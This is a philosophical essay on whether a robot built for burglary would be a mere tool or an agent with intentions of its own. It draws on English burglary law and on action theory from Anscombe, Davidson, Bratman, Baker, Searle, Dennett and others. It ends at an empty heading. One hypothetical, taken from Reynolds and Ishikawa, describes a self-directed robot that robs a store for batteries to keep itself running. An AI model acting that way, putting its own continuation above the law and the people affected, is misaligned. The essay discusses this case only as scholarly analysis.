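# Would a robot built for burglary be a tool or an agent with its own intentions?

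## What tool, agent and intention mean, and four versions of the robot

Burglary is a crime in which someone enters a building without permission, usually in order to steal. Whether an entry is a burglary often depends on the person's intention, which a camera could not record. If two people walk through the same unlocked door on the same night, one to take the silver and the other to get out of the rain, only the first is a burglar. Now suppose that a robot goes through the door and comes out with the silver. It is much less clear whether the intention that makes this entry a burglary belongs to the person who built or sent the robot, or to the robot itself.

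In England and Wales, a person commits burglary under section 9 of the *Theft Act 1968* (1968) by entering a building, or part of one, as a trespasser with intent to steal, inflict grievous bodily harm or do unlawful damage there. A person who enters as a trespasser without such intent also commits burglary if, once inside, he steals or inflicts grievous bodily harm, or attempts either.

If a trespasser already intends to steal when he enters, the burglary is complete on entry. In 1979 the Court of Appeal held a man named Walkington guilty of burglary although he had only gone behind a shop counter and reached into a till that turned out to be empty. Lawyers call this kind of intention, which goes beyond the act itself, ulterior intent. Intention is still required when the trespasser decides to steal only after entering, because theft itself requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently.

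### Where the burglar robot comes from

The example of a burglar robot has no particular inventor, and one place it appears is crime forecasting. In February 2019 the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London brought together 31 delegates (14 academics, 10 from public bodies and 7 from companies) for two days to rate how criminals might exploit artificial intelligence. They compared 18 categories of crime for harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of stopping. Faked audio and video of real people ranked highest. "Burglar bots", small autonomous machines that would help human burglars get into a building, were in the lowest group. The delegates thought them easier to build than more ambitious robots, but useful only for small, local crimes. In this exercise the robot is equipment, because the human burglars supply the purpose and it is autonomous only in the engineer's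 sense that nobody need be at the controls.

In a version from computer ethics, the difficulty lies in the robot's purpose. Reynolds and Ishikawa, in *Robotic Thugs*, a 2007 Ethicomp conference paper, consider when the police would have good reason to arrest a robot, and they present two cases. In one, a gang uses robot security guards because they are less likely than people to inform on the gang or steal some of its goods. They argue that such a robot has no free will and largely carries out what its designers or users intend, so it is an instrument, like a factory that makes illegal products. The police might impound and auction it, but arresting it would be pointless.

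The other case is a robot with free will and goals of its own choosing. It wants to keep running for as long as possible, its power is dangerously low, and it plans and carries out a robbery of batteries from a convenience store. Reynolds and Ishikawa think this robot a likelier lawbreaker. Its designer or owner might share the blame, but the robot chose the crime and committed it. (A robbery is not a burglary, but the question about intention carries over.)

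Comparing the gang's guard with the battery thief is useful but a little too quick, because they differ in almost everything, including free will, the presence of a human principal and the source of the goal. A reader who feels that the battery thief is more to blame cannot tell which difference produced the feeling, and the free will is stipulated. The paper also describes the gang's robot as both an "unwitting accomplice" and something like a factory, but an unwitting accomplice is someone whom others have deceived or kept uninformed, and a factory cannot be deceived or informed.

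### Tools, agents and three accounts of intention

A tool, or instrument, is something whose part in an action is fully explained by the purposes of its user or maker. A crowbar moves as it does because of what the person holding it is trying to do. An agent acts on its own representations of its situation and its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the difference with a fire, which is active when it burns a log, and a cat stalking a bird, which acts in a sense that the fire does not. An older version of the entry sorts behaviour more finely, from involuntary movement through goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, to intentional action and then to the autonomous acts of self-conscious human beings. Agency as defined here begins well below the top of that range and does not by itself imply consciousness. Philosophers separately dispute whether a machine's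 representations have meaning of their own (original intentionality) or get it from people, as printed words do (derived intentionality).

An intention is the state of aiming at an outcome, where the aim selects and guides what one does to bring the outcome about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, doing something intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The Theft Act's "with intent" belongs to the third category, because the trespasser enters with the further aim of stealing. Conradie (2014), in a thesis at Stellenbosch University, identifies Elizabeth Anscombe's, Donald Davidson's and Michael Bratman's theories of what such an aim consists in as the most influential.

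According to Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, stresses how social this approach is, since it starts from something people ask one another rather than from mental states and causes. The question still applies if the person answers "For no particular reason", but someone who says "I did not know I was doing that" rejects it.

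Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's water tank, and filling the tank to poison the people who live there, since somebody has contaminated the water. Each answer to the question "why?" gives a wider description of the same action, and he acts intentionally under each description that he would recognise as what he is doing. Anscombe then supposes instead that the man knows the water is poisoned but does not care, and says he was only doing his job. She argues that this reply gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so it is not the kind of answer that marks an intentional act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the paid pumper as poisoning the household intentionally, though without intending to. The disagreement matters for any hired worker, human or mechanical, who does a job with full information about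 its consequences.

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to watch themselves do it. She extended this to a man directing a project he cannot see, who knows what is going on because he ordered it, though she recognized the problem that his orders might not be carried out. A burglar waiting at home for his robot is in the same position.

On Davidson's causal account, someone acts for a reason when a belief and a "pro-attitude" (a want or other favourable attitude) together make sense of the action and cause it. Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. He may also want a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells, and that would make equal sense of the trip. But the haircut is his reason, because wanting it is what made him go.

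Davidson himself showed that causation by a belief and a desire is not enough for intentional action. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) retells one of his cases. Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's belief and desire put him on the plane, but he reaches his intended destination by luck. In another of Davidson's cases, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. So the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on what the right way is. One well-supported proposal is that the attitude must guide the movement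 throughout. That seems correct for machines as well. A cleaning robot that rolled out of the house with a necklace caught in its brushes would have removed a valuable, but nothing in it would have steered it towards the necklace or corrected its course if the necklace had slipped off.

Bratman argued, against Davidson, that wanting and believing are not enough for intending. A person can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, yet go years without intending to see one. An intention is a commitment that settles a question, so deliberation can stop. Someone who finds holidays in Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive can simply decide on one. The decision then resists reconsideration, requires further decisions about means (how long to stay, which hotel to book) and rules out conflicting options. A burglar who has settled on a house for Tuesday stops comparing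 houses and turns down a dinner invitation for that evening.

Whether a robot could have intentions depends partly on which account is used. A state of a control program could play the role Bratman gives to a plan, which stays in force, generates sub-plans and excludes incompatible options. An engineer could look for such a state, although Bratman too takes intention to involve desire. Davidson's account requires something in the machine that deserves to be called belief and pro-attitude. Berkich, who is friendly to machine intentions, concedes that this takes further argument. On Anscombe's account, a robot would not meet the condition just by producing the sentence "I am taking the silver to sell it", because the answer has to express the agent's own grasp of what it is doing, which gives the action its order of means and ends.

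### Agency, intention and blame

People who argue about thieving robots tend to confuse whether the robot is an agent, whether it intends to steal, and whether anyone can rightly blame it. These questions can have different answers. A dog that wants a bone, remembers where the bone is and digs there is an agent. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, whose views Berkich discusses at length, uses such a dog to illustrate minimal agency, which she also finds in infants and distinguishes from rational and moral agency. If the dog takes a joint of beef from the kitchen next door, it intends to get the beef but hardly intends to steal, since it has no idea that beef belongs to anybody.

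People can be in a similar position. A removal man who empties the wrong house because his client lied to him intends to take the furniture but not to steal it. Criminal lawyers call him an innocent agent. A nine-year-old who slips into a neighbour's house for a games console may well intend to steal it, but an English court cannot convict him because he is under ten.

A robot could therefore be an agent, and could intend to fetch a necklace, without intending to steal it. To intend theft, it would need at least to represent the necklace as another person's property. Even if it did intend to steal, whether it was to blame would still be an open question. In *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto*, Pagallo considered the gang's guard and the battery thief as cases for criminal law, and judged that the guard better fit the technology of the time. He reported the standard legal view that robots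 are not responsible for what they do, because responsibility requires consciousness and robots are not aware of their own conduct. If that view is right, it rules out blaming the robot, but it doesn't rule out agency or intention unless those also require consciousness, which would need a separate defence.

### Four versions of the robot

The gang's guard and the battery thief differ in so many ways that it helps to compare a series of robots, each with more control over what it does than the one before. Each robot has a designer, who builds it and sets or trains its goals, and an operator, who sends it on a particular job. The designer and the operator may be the same person.

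| Version | Who or what settles its movements | Where its goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The steered robot | The operator, moment by moment, by remote control | The operator |
| The scripted robot | A fixed sequence that someone wrote in advance for one house | Whoever wrote the sequence or set it going |
| The planning robot | The robot, from what it finds in the house | The operator, who tells it to bring back valuables |
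| The self-directed robot | The robot | Nobody gave it the goal for that occasion |

Legal Tender, a mid-1990s art and technology project that Pagallo mentions, was a forerunner of sorts to the steered robot. It let remote viewers operate a robot that altered purportedly authentic American banknotes. Few people would attribute an intention to that machine. The scripted robot is more like a toy that Berkich describes, a wind-up car that follows whatever route the notches on a plastic disk set. Nobody steers the robot during the job, but it can't adjust if the householder has moved the sideboard.

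A planning robot, rather than its operator, chooses the means to a goal. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity worked this way. Mission control set a destination, and the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes and picked one. A planning robot in a house may also pick the loot. English courts accept that someone who means to steal anything worth having intends to steal, even with no particular object in mind. The operator's intention can therefore be complete before the robot leaves, even though the robot chooses which items to take.

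The robot that steals batteries is a self-directed robot, since nobody sent it to the shop. But its designer may have built in the aim of staying charged, and in that case the designer's purposes explain more of the theft than the phrase "self-chosen goals" suggests.

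## The case that the robot is only an instrument

The steered robot and the scripted robot are easy to describe as tools, because a person chose every movement. The planning robot is harder, because its operator says only "bring back valuables" and may never learn why it took the necklace and left the clock. If it is still an instrument, either it lacks something a human burglar has, or its ties to the people who built and sent it make its own contribution unimportant.

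### The missing "I"

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that machines are not agents because an agent must be able to form intentions, forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines have no such perspective. Berkich notes that to show computers can't act, Baker needs the stronger premise that machines could never have this perspective, since future machines might have it even if today's machines don't. Baker does intend her reasons to support this stronger premise.

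Baker treats the first premise as a definition. She draws on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda for the second. He held that to intend to do something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought of the form "I shall do A". The thinker need not put this into words, but no name or description can replace the "I". Oedipus, for example, ordered a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he was ordering a search for himself.

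She adds a story about a New York millionaire who loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads about the missing millionaire and believes that this man is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that the millionaire's business has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is rich and that the missing man is poor. A belief he would express with "I" is therefore different from a belief about someone who happens to be him.

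Baker argues that a computer lacks a first-person perspective even if it can print the word "I", which she compares to a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". A woman who complains of heartburn may really be having a mild heart attack, but she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. Baker thinks a computer could make that kind of mistake. It might answer third-person questions about itself and another computer correctly, yet answer every first-person question as if it were the other one. She also argues that no one could program the missing perspective in, because no rule leads from facts about a certain person to the thought that this person is me. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he had killed Laius.

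The planning robot's map of the house will include a symbol for its own position, and its task list may have an entry meaning "this unit will collect the silver from the dining room". For Baker, both would be information about a machine that happens to be the one storing it. She says the same of a self-defrosting refrigerator, which merely defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself. The robot never has the thought "I shall take the silver", so it does not intend to take it, and the only intention belongs to whoever sent it.

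Baker's claim about programming is weaker than it looks. A designer does not have to derive the robot's point of view from neutral facts, because the robot's sensors already measure distances from where it stands and its commands go to its own motors. Suppose the robot sees a machine in a hall mirror and plans a route around it, then matches the reflection's movements to its own motor commands and stops treating the reflection as an obstacle. To explain the change, an engineer would have to distinguish the robot's representing *that machine* as in the hall from its representing *itself* as in the hall. Baker holds that describing a computer never requires this distinction, but here it seems to. She could answer that the robot has only become better at keeping track of objects and has not become self-conscious. That is probably true, but intending may not require self-consciousness.

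Berkich argues that an agent need not think of itself as "I". Davidson's account requires a belief and a favourable attitude to cause the action in the right way, but it does not mention an "I". Baker could reply that the belief must still be about oneself, since a burglar who opens a drawer to get the silver has to believe that *he* will get it by opening the drawer. Berkich answers that a belief can be about the agent without the agent thinking of itself as "I". This requires self-representation, which a machine could have even if nobody had solved the problem of consciousness.

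Berkich also imagines Thog, a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the delay would very likely kill him. This example is a weaker objection than Berkich's reply about the content of the belief, because Baker's account makes intention a disposition, and having a disposition takes no time. She says that a person can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever putting that intention into a sentence. Cappelen and Dever's *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) also supports the reply about content. It offers "impersonal action rationalizations", which explain a person's action without citing any first-person attitude. If even some of these explanations are adequate, first-person thought is not essential to action.

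Baker later separated two kinds of first-person perspective. A dog that digs up its bone has a rudimentary one, because it perceives and acts from the centre of its own world without any concept of itself. She thought this enough for minimal agency. People also have a robust perspective, which includes the ability to think of themselves as themselves. Baker conceded less here than it may appear, because in 1981 she had already allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense, and that chimpanzees trained to recognise themselves might have a rudimentary self-consciousness. She also kept the stronger notion. In *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, she makes the capacity to think of oneself without using a name or description necessary for all self-knowledge.

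Berkich, not Baker, suggested extending the rudimentary perspective to robots. Baker had removed one obstacle, since she came to deny that being made for a purpose makes a thing deficient. She also thought the line between artefacts and natural objects was blurring, and gave the example of rats with implanted electrodes that direct their movements. But she did not explain how a creature with a rudimentary perspective acquires a robust one, as children do.

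Baker's original argument still identifies a real limit. A planning robot with at most a rudimentary perspective could not wonder whether it ought to be a thief, or later recognise the theft as something it had done. Those abilities matter a great deal to blame, but Baker does not show that a robot needs them to aim to take the silver and adjust its movements until it succeeds.

### Borrowed meaning

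Baker granted, for the sake of argument, that machines have internal states with content, but John Searle (1980) did not. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, he held that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals, and that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it.

Searle distinguished original (or intrinsic) intentionality from derived intentionality and from mere "as if" talk. A thirsty man's desire is about water whether or not anyone interprets it. The French sentence for "I am very thirsty" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Someone who says a lawn is thirsty is speaking figuratively, since the lawn doesn't want anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* says he sought to ground the meaning of language in the biologically more basic intentionality of the mind. In an exchange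 in The New York Review of Books, he likewise said that information exists in books, computers and temperature gauges only in a derivative form that depends on conscious minds.

On this view, the planning robot's stored instruction, "steal the silver", is like the French sentence. Engineers assigned that meaning to a pattern of electrical states, which means nothing to the robot. A neighbour who sees the robot search the sideboard and says it wants the silver is speaking figuratively, as people do when they say a lawn wants water.

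The robot would also produce representations that no engineer thought of, such as a map of a particular house with a locked cabinet on the landing. One might object that the meaning of such a map can't come from the engineers, but Searle's temperature gauge suggests an answer. Even when the gauge shows a temperature that nobody has in mind, the needle's position means that temperature only because someone marked the scale. In the same way, the robot's map could get its meaning from the designers' conventions for making maps, even if they have never seen the house.

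Searle's best-known argument for this view is the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to return answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* reports his response that he could internalize the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He added that if processing information were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one.

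Other critics proposed giving the computer a body, so that its symbols would have the right causal connections to things in the world. The planning robot is such a machine. Searle answered that some of the characters reaching the man in the room might come from a camera, and some of those he sends out might move a mechanical arm, without his knowing it. In a burglary, the arm could steal a silver spoon while the man went on matching characters.

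Better behaviour from the robot, such as a cleverer search or a claim to love silver, could not refute this argument, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's. A critic has to dispute his account of where meaning comes from, for instance by arguing that any state, in a brain or a machine, is about silver because it has the right causal link to silver.

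Observing the robot can't show that Searle is right either. In a letter to The New York Review of Books about a 1990 review, he rejected the view that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors. He wrote that certain neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and that any other system would need the relevant causal powers. But he called those processes "largely unknown", so nobody could check a robot for the equivalent. If the Chinese room argument works, it shows that the planning robot's program is not enough to give it intentions, but it leaves open whether the robot has them for some other reason.

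Searle sometimes claimed more than his Chinese room argument supports. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him as writing that superintelligent computers would have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". To support that claim, he would also need to show that nothing else about such machines could supply what the program lacks.

He also had a more radical argument, which Preston reconstructs in a conference paper. It holds that computation is the manipulation of symbols, and that whether something counts as a symbol depends on an observer, not on physics. So nothing is a computer unless someone assigns it that role. If this is right, the robot plans only from our point of view. Still, which way its wheels turn depends physically on whether the silver is in the dining room or upstairs. Someone who finds agency in this kind of guided movement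 doesn't have to call it computation first.

The Chinese room is also about understanding language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could grant a sophisticated robot the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog but deny that it understands any natural language. The planning robot has to understand its instruction in some sense, but most of its work in the house is keeping track of objects and getting hold of them, which is closer to what a dog does.

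### The people behind the robot

Deborah Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, accepts that computers have intentionality, though in a much thinner sense than Searle's. A designer sets up a device to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it remains set to do so when the designer is absent. She concludes that computers belong to the moral world as moral entities but are not moral agents.

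Johnson tests computers against five conditions from the standard philosophical theory of action. There must be an agent with an internal mental state, an outward bodily event, a causal link between the two, an effect in the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She thinks computers plausibly satisfy everything except the requirement of a mental state, which has to include an "intending to act" that she traces to the agent's freedom. For example, John and Jack may have identical beliefs and desires about Mary, who is about to do something reprehensible, and both may see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson's explanation is that John freely formed an intending to act.

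Johnson also describes a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the soldiers who laid it nor the people who designed it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded under a footstep, so it would be a mistake to treat the death like one caused by a falling rock. She then considers a program that spreads malicious code from computer to computer and learns from each attempt, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. She says this changes nothing essential. The designer and the user have engaged in risky behaviour, and the program acts together with them.

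Johnson's account fits the planning robot well. The operator does not know which drawer the robot will open, but he has sent a device built to find valuables into a house that contains some, so the theft is no less his. Another strength of the account is that it does not treat the robot as a neutral object, since what a device is poised to do affects what people can do and are likely to do.

Her case against machine agency is weaker. She admits that some computers may be non-deterministic, but says we cannot know whether their non-determinism is or will be like ours in the morally relevant way, which she calls mysterious. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers can never be autonomous moral agents. She is also discussing moral agency, which requires more than agency as defined here. The planning robot would be a mere tool only if other people's purposes completely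 explained its part in the theft. The operator's purposes explain why it took something valuable, but an explanation of why it took the necklace and left the clock must also include what it detected in the house and how it compared the two.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Joanna Bryson (2010) considers what happens when people stop thinking of robots as tools. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that robots are not persons. The operator is normally at fault for damage done with a tool, though the manufacturer may be at fault if poor manufacturing caused it. She argues that if people start to blame the robot, the humans and institutions behind it can escape responsibility. She sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous gun when nobody expects it from a dishwasher. She also gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, where nobody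 is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning.

Bryson is surely right that a court should not accept an operator's excuse that he only asked for valuables and the robot chose the house. *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a related post from Princeton CITP, makes the same point about robots in war and at work. It argues that people use robots to kill or replace one another, and that phrases such as "killer robots" protect the people and organisations that are the real moral actors.

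But a bad consequence of calling something an agent doesn't prove that it isn't one. If a man hires a human burglar, everyone agrees that the burglar is an agent and that the man who hired him is still responsible. The danger Bryson describes comes from assuming that responsibility must pass to the robot once it counts as an agent. One can reject that assumption without deciding whether the robot is an agent.

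Bryson partly anticipates this, since she says she will use "correct" to mean both what is accurate about robots and what would be appropriate to build and sell. Much of her chapter concerns the second sense. She wants robots to be replaceable, with their memories backed up, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person rather than a robot from a fire. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) argues that people will own whatever they manufacture and should not own moral subjects, so they should build robots without the critical traits of moral subjects. This advice would be pointless if no robot could have those traits.

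Bryson also attributes more agency to robots than her conclusion suggests. In the 2010 chapter she calls a digital assistant "an agent, an actor", and says that an autonomous robot by definition has its own motivational structure and decision mechanisms. She contrasts such robots with remotely operated avatars, which have no internal motivation. By this distinction, only the steered robot would be an avatar. For Bryson, the planning robot is still a tool because people chose its motivations. Her factual case therefore depends on the claim that a goal chosen by a designer can't also be the robot's own, which needs a separate argument.

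In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) restates the instrument view for the period after ChatGPT. He says agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. He argues that AI systems don't meet this standard because people set their "intentions" from outside and the systems then behave deterministically. A chatbot's answers vary because developers deliberately built in some randomness. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, its makers and operators adjust it, as they would any other equipment. Like Bryson, Rehak worries that talk of AI agents distracts from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use the systems.

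The planning robot maps the house and compares routes, so it meets one item on Rehak's list, a representation of its situation, at least in the engineer's sense. Rehak also requires a conscious decision and responsibility, which many accounts of agency in animals and infants leave out. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, traces part of the disagreement to different uses of the word "agent". In AI research, an agent is anything that turns perceptions into actions, and its goals may come from outside. Philosophers usually expect an agent to deliberate about goals it set for itself. Spiegel also allows that an artificial system might be an intentional agent without being a moral one, as she says of infants and complex animals.

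Unlike Baker and Johnson, Rehak attaches a condition to his view. He says that design decisions, including random factors and errors, primarily explain what AI systems do "as long as there is no AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human-like abilities. On his view, then, the AI systems that companies have built so far are tools, but later ones might not be. Many of his examples are chatbots and programs for playing games or recognising images, which, unlike a burglary robot, do not have to move through an unfamiliar house.

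## The case that the robot has intentions of its own

Anyone watching the planning robot would say that it is looking for the silver and wants to get into the dining room. Searle would call that a figure of speech, but other philosophers think it could be literally true. Daniel Dennett argues that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it reliably predicts what it will do. Functionalists argue that a system has an intention if one of its internal states plays the role that an intention plays in a person. A robot could meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

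### Predicting what the robot will do

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. This would work in principle, but a computer has too many parts for anyone to do it. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will work as designed, as a typist expects the bell to ring near the margin. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent can still use the intentional stance. He assumes that the computer has information about the board and the goal of winning, works out the most rational move, and expects the computer to make it.

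Suppose the planning robot is heading for a sideboard full of silver when it finds the dining-room door locked. A neighbour who knows nothing about robotics can predict that it will go round and try the door from the kitchen, because it wants the silver, believes the silver is in the dining room and has just discovered that this door won't open. If that door is locked too, the robot will probably look for valuables in another room. The neighbour can't predict how sharply the robot will turn or which drawer it will open first. Dennett makes the same point about chess, where the intentional stance narrows a player's many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

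The robot is after the silver and takes whatever route is open. If a piano had blocked the door, or if the robot had started from the stairs, it would still have gone to the kitchen, though its wheels would have turned differently each time. An engineer with a complete description of its circuits could predict every turn of its wheels, but that calculation would not show that the robot would have gone to the kitchen in the other cases too.

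Dennett (1981) makes this point in *True Believers*, in reply to an objection from Robert Nozick. Nozick imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict human beings particle by particle. They would not need to credit anyone with beliefs, so perhaps beliefs exist only for observers with limited knowledge. Dennett answers that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors and still miss that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real whether or not the Martians notice it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a similar argument about animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers all and only those cases.

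Dennett's claim became stronger between the two papers. In 1971 he wrote that his definition did not say such systems really have beliefs and desires, and that they could just as well be called "Intentional whatnots". By 1981 he held that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. In his view, people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. Only this later claim implies that the planning robot really has beliefs.

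The scripted robot fails this test at the locked door. Someone who thought it wanted the silver would predict a detour, but it drives into the door. The steered robot is a harder case because it does go round by the kitchen, but the operator steers it that way after seeing the locked door on his screen. If his connection failed, the robot would stop in the hall, so an observer predicts its movements better by attributing the beliefs to the operator than to the robot.

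### The thermostat objection

Dennett's standard seems to count too many things as having beliefs. He is willing to say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. If a thermostat has beliefs, saying that a robot has them may not mean much.

Dennett excludes some things, such as a lectern, from having beliefs and desires. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there correctly predicts that it won't move, but adds no predictive power because everyone already knew that.

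Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case, though it has no concept of heat. Connected to different equipment, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little in its internal state ties it to temperature. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to put to another use without reorganising it, and fewer interpretations of its states fit. Eventually it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. Dennett thinks there is no "magic moment" at which this happens, and that human beings are much further along the same scale.

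The planning robot has a much stronger claim to intentions than the thermostat. It recognises silver, maps rooms and changes its route when a door won't open, so nobody could connect it to a water tank and have it work, as they could with a thermostat. It may still understand only part of what it is doing. If it identifies valuables by comparing objects with a catalogue of shapes and prices, there is a good case that it has beliefs about where the teapot is, but a much weaker case that it has beliefs about ownership.

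The argument about food-seeking suggests another difference between the robot and a thermostat. One simple mechanism explains every time a thermostat closes its switch, so saying what the thermostat wants adds nothing, but no mechanism that simple explains all the robot's detours.

But even if Dennett is right, the neighbour only had to attribute a belief and a desire to the robot to predict the detour. Bratman's example of the person who wants clean teeth but never intends to see a dentist showed that someone can have a belief and a desire without an intention. To find out whether the robot also has intentions, we have to examine what else happens inside it.

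### A state that does an intention's work

A functionalist can read the planning theory of Bratman (1987) as defining intention by what it does. On this reading, a state is an intention if it settles a choice, prompts a search for means, excludes conflicting options and persists until the job is done, whether it is in a brain or a computer.

Computer scientists have used the theory in roughly this way. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) outlined an architecture for an agent with limited time to think, whose plans reduce how much more reasoning it has to do. By default, the agent discards options that conflict with its current plan, but some can override this. *Planning Agents* dates the first working program with separate beliefs, desires and intentions to 1987. The four robots differ greatly in how well they fill the roles Bratman gives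 intentions.

| Version | Settles a choice | Looks for means | Excludes conflicting options | Persists until done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | No, the operator does | No | No | Only while the operator does |
| Scripted | No, its programmer did | No | No, it never considers any | It finishes its movements, whatever they achieve |
| Planning | Yes, about what to take and how | Yes | Yes, if it keeps to a plan | Yes, if it keeps to a plan |
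| Self-directed | Yes, including whether to steal | Yes | Yes, if it keeps to a plan | Yes, if it keeps to a plan |

Persisting in an aim means trying something else when one method fails, and stopping once the aim is achieved or out of reach. The scripted robot might look persistent because nothing distracts it, but it would not try another method. If the householder had moved the silver, the robot would close its gripper on empty air and leave with nothing.

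A planning robot can form intentions of its own. Suppose it finds a necklace and a clock of equal value and can carry only one. It settles on the necklace and works out how to reach it. It then rejects any step that would need its gripper for something else, and it keeps trying to get the necklace when the first route is blocked. The operator decided that the robot should bring back valuables, but the robot settled on this necklace. In the same way, a removal man's plan to carry out the wardrobe first is his own, even though the client chose the house.

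Another planning robot might instead recalculate its best next movement from scratch many times a second. It too would go round by the kitchen, and the neighbour would predict the detour just as well. But if the clock came to look slightly more valuable than its current target, the robot would turn towards the clock, and a moment later it might turn back. On Dennett's account this robot has beliefs and desires, but it has no intention in Bratman's sense because nothing in it resists reconsideration. An engineer could tell the two designs apart by reading the program, or by giving the robot two targets of nearly equal value and watching whether it wavers.

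Bratman's theory is about human beings, and the functionalist extends it beyond them. "We are planning creatures", he wrote in *Two Faces of Intention*, where he argued that plans guide conduct in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not. He does not reduce an intention to a desire and a belief, but the planners he describes also have desires, which help make some options attractive to them. A robot that keeps to a plan does what a human planner does with an intention, but a critic can still say that nothing in the robot counts as a desire.

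### Raising an arm

In *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser (1994) argues that Searle's own theory of action makes it hard to maintain, as Searle would, that the robot's states are intentions only in our description of them. On that theory, an intention causes the movement when a person raises an arm, but not when somebody else lifts it. People make the same distinction with robots. A technician can lift a robot's arm to check its alignment, or a short circuit can jerk it upwards, and neither is the same as the robot raising its arm. So either robots have intentions, or something other than intention separates action from mere movement and Searle's analysis is wrong. Hauser concludes that robots act in either case.

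Searle could give up his analysis of action and still deny that robots have intentions. Hauser notes that the wind can uproot a tree without intending anything, so he has to show that robots act in a fuller sense than the wind does. He does this by distinguishing aims from side effects. If a robot flips a switch to turn on a light, and the light alerts a prowler, then turning on the light was the robot's aim and alerting the prowler was a side effect, just as it would be for a person.

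His other example is a computer that gets a printer ready. The printer is to the east, so the computer also sends electric signals east. If somebody moved the printer west, the computer would still get it ready, but it would send the signals west. We can tell which description of the computer's action fits its aim by looking at what it would do if things were different.

This test helps identify what the burglar robot is aiming at. If the silver were in the attic, the planning robot would go there, so it is aiming at the silver and not at the dining room. If it would also take silver that the operator had lent to the householder, it is aiming at silver regardless of who owns it. A robot that took only other people's property, and not the operator's, would be a better candidate for having an intention to steal.

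Gunderson replied to Hauser that such machines do act but lack the mental properties their actions seem to indicate, since people have a strong intuition that the machines are not conscious. Hauser answered that the machines' performances are some evidence of mental properties, and that considerations about consciousness are not enough to override that evidence. His argument is more vulnerable where he identifies the robot's aim with what its designers programmed it to do, because Searle can accept everything he says about side effects and still insist that the aim is the designers'.

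### Recent accounts of artificial agency

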